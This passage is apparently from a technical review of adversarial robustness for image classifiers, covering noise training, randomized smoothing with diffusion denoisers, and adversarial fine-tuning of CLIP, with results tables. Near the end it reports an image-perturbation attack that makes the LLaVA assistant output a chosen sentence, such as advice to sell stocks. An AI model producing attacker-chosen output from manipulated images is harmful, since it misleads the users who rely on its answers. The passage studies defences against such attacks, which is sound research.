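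Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Rescaling keeps the length of the noise at 135, so the generator cannot raise the loss by making the noise stronger. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and 20% gets noise from earlier ones. Without the earlier generators, ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. Every third of an epoch, a fresh generator replaces the current one in case the current one gets stuck.

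To compare the models, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each test image until the classifier made a mistake. The table gives the median length of the noise at that point.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Training on learned noise nearly doubled the amount of Gaussian noise the network could withstand, while clean accuracy stayed at 76.0%. It helped only slightly with the 12 non-noise corruptions, where accuracy was 47.7%, 0.6 points higher than with training on plain Gaussian noise. A second generator let neighbouring pixels vary together, which produces patterns a little like snow. Accuracy on snow was 39% with this generator and 36% with the first, but the average over the 12 corruptions did not improve.

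### Noise patches and stability training

Covering every image with noise can lower clean accuracy. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) therefore added noise only to a randomly placed square in the image. They trained new networks this way instead of fine-tuning existing ones.

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then error on corrupted images relative to the ordinary network (CIFAR-10) or the ordinary ResNet-50 (ImageNet). Lower error is better.

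| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Noise on the whole image | Noise on a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% / 1.00 | 94.1% / 0.89 | 96.6% / 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4% / 1.00 | 75.6% / 0.90 | 76.0% / 0.87 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6% / 0.88 | 78.7% / 0.80 | 78.7% / 0.74 |

Training with patches of noise gave fewer errors on corrupted images than training with noise over the full image in all three networks. The claim that patches also improve clean accuracy holds for CIFAR-10 and barely for ResNet-200, but ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points. Fine-tuning with noise on batches that were half clean images matched the patch-trained ResNet-50 on clean images (75.9%) and was more accurate on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that don't involve noise (47.1% against 43.7%).

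Stability training protects clean accuracy by applying the cross-entropy only to the clean image. It adds a penalty if the prediction for a noisy copy differs, so it resembles TRADES with random noise in place of the attack. Rusak and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff that found it effective against a range of distortions. However, it is the noise-based defence that had almost no robust accuracy in the tests by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, so it cannot replace TRADES against attacks.

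### How well does noise training resist attacks?

Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one colour level, or a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. They also used an ℓ2 budget of about 0.12. Clean accuracy differs slightly from the earlier table.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
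| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Fine-tuning on noise raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by ten points without lowering clean accuracy. But perturbations far below the usual budget still turned almost two-thirds of the noise-trained model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with hardly any of the adversarially trained model's. Little or none of the ten-point gain would probably remain at 4/255.

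Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) make a stronger claim for noise in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They combined Gaussian noise with two ways of making a network less confident. Label smoothing trains it towards less than full certainty in the correct class, and logit squeezing penalises large scores in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. Noise was essential, since an MNIST model with strong logit squeezing had 0% accuracy under PGD without noise and 76% with it.

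These results need to be re-tested, as Croce and Hein later did for other defences. Shrinking a network's scores also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack may have failed even though adversarial examples were close by. Logit squeezing grew out of work on logit pairing, and Rusak and colleagues note that adversarial logit pairing later turned out not to increase robustness.

Noise may work better where data is plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training images. Training with Gaussian noise removed most adversarial errors, and the remaining ones tended to be on images that are also hard for people. Ford and colleagues found a 22-point gap between training and test accuracy, which shows how much the finite size of real datasets matters when training with noise.

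### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns resistance to noise into a guarantee against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with any base classifier and proceed as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Classify every copy with the base classifier.
3. Answer with the most common class.
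4. Use the shares of the vote to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the answer.

If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class at most p_B, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 80% of noisy copies "cat" and 15% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.04, so R = 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47. "Cat" will still win the vote after any change to the image shorter than 0.47.

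The proof asks how much damage an attack δ could do if the base classifier were as unhelpful as its vote shares allow. With two classes, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies towards this boundary and lowers the winning share from p_A to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With p_A = 97.7% and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the share to 84%, and one of length 1 can lower it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. The guaranteed radius is therefore 1. Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to estimate where a network fails. For a smoothed classifier, this geometry gives a guarantee, because no base classifier with these vote shares can lose its majority to a shorter attack.

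Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. With 100,000 copies, the guaranteed radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if the network puts every copy in the same class. A prediction without a guarantee needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds.

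Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least r. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that size, whereas accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
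| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so the guarantee lowered accuracy by between 9 and 32 points. The radii are also small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, shifts each value by a third of a colour level. Covering every ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. The guarantees cover larger ℓ∞ attacks on small images, where a radius of 0.5 is enough for all attacks up to 2/255, though 8/255 would require 1.74.

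### Putting a denoiser in front of a pre-trained classifier

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images. Ordinary training does not include such images. In the test by Rusak and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified half of the photographs once the noise reached a length of 39 (σ ≈ 0.1). Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

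*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by leaving a pre-trained classifier unchanged and placing a network that removes noise in front of it. With a specially trained denoiser, it reached 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues achieved.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pre-trained diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. At each level, the model expects an image scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α. Carlini and colleagues choose the level at which

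$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

multiply the noisy image by √α and run the denoiser once. An unchanged BEiT-L, a large vision transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, then classifies the result.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

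The zeros appear because the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ with the 10,000 copies used here. Compared with the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues at radius 0.5, the smoothed BEiT-L had 16 points higher clean accuracy and 22 points higher certified accuracy without any new training, but BEiT-L is a much larger network with more pre-training data. Smoothing lowered BEiT-L's clean accuracy by 6 points at the lowest noise level and by 29 at the highest.

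An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives a better idea of what the pre-trained classifier contributes. Carlini and colleagues compared a wide residual network trained only on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, using the same diffusion model for both. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised images.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
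| Wide residual network | 83.8% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ViT-B, pre-trained | 88.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Wide residual network, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 91.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the pre-trained ViT-B led by six to seven points of certified accuracy. Fine-tuning on denoised images removed most of that lead at radius 0.5 and all of it at radius 1.0, but the ViT-B kept a five-point advantage on clean images. The architectures also differ, so pre-training may not fully explain even this advantage.

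Training the diffusion model on the full range of noise levels helped. The ViT-B reached 72.3% accuracy on images that this model denoised at σ = 0.5, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level.

Diffusion models can also supply features instead of cleaned images. In 2025, *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* trained small classifiers on the frozen features of public diffusion models. The classifiers were somewhat resistant to attacks after very little training, but the best adversarially trained networks had higher clean and robust accuracy.

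### Combining noise with attacks

Adversarial examples remain useful even when noise provides the guarantee. SmoothAdv, a method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training, had 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, seven points more than training with noise alone. Its clean accuracy was 65%, two points lower. Carlini and colleagues also list CIFAR-10 results for SmoothAdv with extra training data, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.6% to 63.4% and clean accuracy from 75.6% to 80.1%.

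Strong noise makes this combination risky. At σ = 1, a diffusion model may fill in details from the wrong class, so the denoised picture no longer shows the labelled object. Training on such pictures teaches the classifier false labels, and adversarially perturbing them makes the problem worse.

In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) use the pre-trained classifier to filter out these pictures. For each training image, they make several noisy copies, denoise them and train only on those that the classifier still recognises. They add an attack only if the classifier recognises all the copies. The table shows the effect on a pre-trained ViT-B at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10.

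| Fine-tuning on denoised images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All copies, no attacks | 54.4% | 28.1% |
| Recognised copies, attacks only if all are recognised | 48.1% | 32.5% |
| Recognised copies, attacks on every image | 11.2% | 10.2% |

The last model failed to learn. Its certified accuracy was about 10% at every radius up to 1.5, as a constant classifier's would be. The noise alone did not cause the failure, because fine-tuning without attacks converged at the same σ. Cohen and colleagues also trained on ImageNet at σ = 1 without a collapse. Strong noise therefore seems easier to learn from than strong attacks, although accuracy under strong noise is low.

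The filter can also slow the start of training. At first, the pre-trained classifier may recognise none of an image's denoised copies, which leaves no copy of that image to learn from. When this happens, Jang and colleagues keep the copy with the highest score for the correct class.

On ImageNet, a ViT-B fine-tuned with LoRA, which changed only about 1% of its weights, reached 39.4% certified accuracy and 66.2% clean accuracy at radius 2.0. The unchanged BEiT-L of Carlini and colleagues, more than three times as large, reached 29.5% and 60.0%. At radius 0.5, the ViT-B's certified accuracy was only 0.8 points higher than the BEiT-L's, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

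## Can image-text models such as CLIP be made robust and keep their accuracy on new classes?

Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP far more robust, even on datasets it did not see during fine-tuning, but it lowers clean accuracy on those datasets. With perturbations of up to 2/255, the best methods lose about six or seven points of clean accuracy on average. The loss is small for everyday objects but can exceed 20 points for food or satellite images.

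### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions. Its image encoder φ turns an image into a list of features, and its text encoder ψ does the same for text. Training moved each image's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

To classify an image, an engineer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP picks the text whose features point in the direction most similar to the image's. The measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The probability of class k is

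$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x),\psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where t_k is the text for class k and the temperature τ is 1/100. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.29 with "cat", 0.25 with "dog" and 0.22 with "car". The probabilities are then 98.1%, 1.8% and 0.1%. CLIP looks very confident, but an attacker only has to close a gap of 0.04.

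The text features act as the classification layer, so a new task needs only a new list of class names. This is called zero-shot classification. It gives fine-tuning a third aim besides clean and robust accuracy on the training task, which is to keep both high on classes and datasets not used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet changes the image encoder but not the text features, so the image features of other classes can move away from their matching text features.

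### Two losses: TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues proposed the first method, TeCoA, in 2023. It is adversarial training with the ImageNet class names in place of a last layer. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts. With φ₀ for the original image encoder and x′ for the attacked version of image x, the losses for one image are

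$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x'),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\varphi(x'),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}=\|\varphi(x')-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Both methods find x′ with PGD and update only the image encoder, so the text encoder remains open to attacks on text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore applies a similar loss to the text encoder.

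During training, TeCoA compares image features only with the 1,000 ImageNet class names. A change to the features that preserves those comparisons does not increase the training loss, even if it ruins the match with the name of an aircraft. TeCoA also ignores the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. This does not affect zero-shot classification, but it can harm larger systems that use the features directly.

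FARE protects the features themselves. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions of x′, so a low FARE loss also keeps φ(x) close to φ₀(x), and with it the similarity to any text. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this similarity changes by at most

$$\frac{2\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2}$$

In the cat example, the prediction is safe if each similarity changes by less than 0.02, so the features may move by up to 1% of their length. Real features move much further. With all features scaled to length 1, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) measured a typical distance of about 0.4 for FARE and 0.67 for TeCoA. The theorem therefore explains why FARE should keep more clean accuracy, but it does not guarantee any particular prediction.

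FARE copies the original model's mistakes because it uses no labels that could correct them. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They tested the model with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The last three columns show averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

| Model and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 2/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust at 2/255 | Other datasets, robust at 4/255 |
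|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, TeCoA had higher clean and robust accuracy than the original CLIP. But CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels, and ordinary fine-tuning would be a harder baseline. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was 7 points higher than TeCoA's at both perturbation budgets used in training, but 6 and 12 points lower than the original CLIP's.

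FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of medical image. On PCAM, the FARE model scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also reports higher clean accuracy for FARE than for TeCoA. On 15 new datasets, the original CLIP averaged 62.5%, while FARE averaged 58.3% and TeCoA 53.6% after training at 1/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which combines the two methods, also found that TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet and FARE was more robust on other datasets.

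### Using the original model as a guide

PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keeps TeCoA's labels and adds two terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

Here p stands for the class probabilities of the model being trained and p₀ for those of the original CLIP. The α term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's. The β term pushes the model toward the same prediction on the clean and the attacked image, as TRADES does.

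They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and tested it on that dataset and 15 others:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust, ten-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8% | 13.8% | not reported |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |

PMG-AFT was 8.7 points more accurate than TeCoA on clean images and 4.3 points less accurate than the original CLIP. It slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacked images and lost five points. Fine-tuning on a small dataset evidently makes CLIP worse at other tasks whether or not the training images are attacked. However, the ordinary run had no guide and might have kept more accuracy with one.

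Adding the α term alone raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy under PGD by 1.5 points. Adding the β term as well raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

When Wang, Zhang and colleagues matched features by squared distance instead of matching probabilities, clean accuracy fell to 38.3% and robust accuracy to 22.9%. This seems to contradict FARE's success with feature matching. One possible reason is that PMG-AFT feeds the original model the attacked image, which may already have distorted the features PMG-AFT is supposed to preserve, while FARE feeds it the clean image.

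### LORE: a limit on how far clean features may move

FARE trains only on attacked images and protects clean ones indirectly. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy fell sharply early in FARE training when the budget was large, such as 8/255. LORE minimises the same loss under an added condition:

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

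With ρ = 0.1, clean features may move by up to √0.1, or 32%, of their original length. The training loss includes any excess over this limit, multiplied by a weight that a small second network sets for each image. This network learns to raise the weight where the features have moved too far. A penalty with the same weight for every image gave a worse trade-off.

The table shows averages over 13 new datasets for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet, under the same two Auto-PGD attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used. The attack budget is the same in training and testing. CLIP without fine-tuning had 64.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

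| Budget | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, clean | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 26.7% | 57.0% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 18.2% | 50.2% | 22.5% |

LORE improved both measures at every budget, and its lead in clean accuracy grew as the attacks became stronger. However, its clean accuracy was still 3.5 points below that of untouched CLIP at 1/255 and 13.8 points below at 4/255.

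### AGFT: the original model's answers as soft labels

*AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) again uses class probabilities. It has the same form as TeCoA, but its target is the original CLIP's full set of probabilities on the clean image, softened by a factor γ of 0.4, instead of the one correct label. With AGFT's settings, the target for the cat image above would be 94.1% cat, 5.3% dog and 0.6% car. After training, the model should still give "dog" a small probability for a cat image, and keeping such similarities between classes may help with classes that are not in the training data.

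They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and averaged the results over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the perturbation size used in training. Before fine-tuning, CLIP had 66.2% clean accuracy.

| Budget | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | AGFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.9% / 37.0% | 59.2% / 40.1% | 61.4% / 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 49.7% / 25.1% | 54.7% / 30.6% | 56.9% / 33.3% |
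| 4/255 | 38.2% / 13.2% | 34.6% / 5.2% | 49.5% / 21.3% |

AGFT was better than both earlier methods at every budget, but its clean accuracy was 5, 9 and 17 points lower than untouched CLIP's. Its lead also depends on the attack. At 1/255, it beat GLADIATOR, the strongest competitor, by 3.1 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack.

The very poor result for PMG-AFT at 4/255 is probably due to its training settings. When Cui, Guan and Zhang fine-tuned a model with it on ImageNet at the same budget and tested on a similar set of datasets, the model reached 42.0% clean and 17.6% robust accuracy.

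### The newest comparison

Cui, Guan and Zhang tested TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and AGFT side by side with their own method, TRAG. The comparison does not include LORE. All of these methods except TeCoA penalise movement away from the original features in some way. If Δr is the change from the original clean features to the new attacked ones, with both scaled to length 1, the penalty in TRAG is

$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\, \Delta r$$

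Plain feature matching sets M_x to the identity matrix, which penalises every direction equally, while matching probabilities penalises only the directions that separate the listed class names. To build M_x, TRAG slightly changes the numbers that represent each class name and records how the text features shift. It puts a heavier penalty on directions in which they shift strongly, since movement along those directions is likely to change an image's meaning. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

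The table gives results for a ViT-B/32 trained and tested at 2/255, under 20-step versions of the two Auto-PGD attacks. The averages for the other 15 datasets are recalculated from the published results to leave out ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 61.9% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 55.7% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
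| FARE | 56.9% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| AGFT | 59.9% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 71.2% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

TRAG had the highest clean and robust accuracy of the fine-tuned models, but it was seven points less accurate than the original CLIP on the other datasets. Much of its improvement comes from combining labels with feature matching. TeCoA's loss with plain feature matching reached 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets, compared with 59.6% and 35.1% for TRAG.

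The averages also hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 97.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 56.8% |
| Food | 83.5% | 62.8% | 19.9% |
| Flowers | 66.2% | 49.9% | 19.0% |
| Cars | 58.6% | 45.3% | 11.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.7% | 22.8% | 11.2% |

TRAG kept nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy on new classes that resemble those in ImageNet. On classes that ImageNet barely covers, it lost 13 to 21 points and gained little robustness. The 11.2% on EuroSAT is about what guessing would give, since the dataset has ten classes.

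Fine-tuning on more varied images might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used captioned web images. Its robust accuracy averaged 20.6% on four variants of ImageNet at 1/255, compared with 19.7% for PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, it was eight points behind. When Cui, Guan and Zhang replaced ImageNet with a collection of captioned web images, FARE and TRAG both lost clean and robust accuracy. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trained with captions and reports much higher robust accuracy than TeCoA and PMG-AFT, with clean accuracy slightly below FARE's.

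### Robust encoders inside larger models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA, for example, a small network passes the encoder's features to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder with a robust one and left everything else unchanged. The table shows caption quality on photographs from the COCO dataset, measured by CIDEr, a score for how well a caption agrees with captions written by people.

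| Encoder and training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

Robustness therefore carries over, and FARE again lost less performance than TeCoA on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with the FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at that budget.

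However, a model's robust accuracy as a classifier is a poor predictor of its robustness in LLaVA. In tests by Cui, Guan and Zhang at 2/255, AGFT's ViT-L/14 classified images with higher robust accuracy than FARE's (46.8% versus 45.0%), but its caption score under attack in LLaVA was 38.4, compared with 70.1 for FARE and 73.5 for TRAG. AGFT controls only how similar the features are to class names, while LLaVA uses the features themselves. On the smaller ViT-B/32, AGFT moved the features about twice as far as FARE did.

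FARE's protection also weakens against stronger attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested encoders in LLaVA with a combination of attacks at 8/255. With FARE, the average caption score over two datasets fell from 87.6 on clean images to 13.0 under attack. With an encoder of the same size from the first stage of AdvXL, which had trained on attacked web images and their captions, it fell from 96.1 to 41.6. The AdvXL encoder's clean score was only four points below that of the original CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) likewise found that adversarial pre-training of CLIP made LLaVA more robust than FARE did, with little or no loss of performance on clean images. Both encoders needed far more computation than FARE's two epochs of fine-tuning.

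Adversarial training of LLaVA itself improved robustness only when the image encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was zero. With the AdvXL encoder, it raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the clean score from 96.1 to 92.1. The training updated the language model and the network connecting it to the image encoder but kept the encoder fixed, so it could not make CLIP's features robust.
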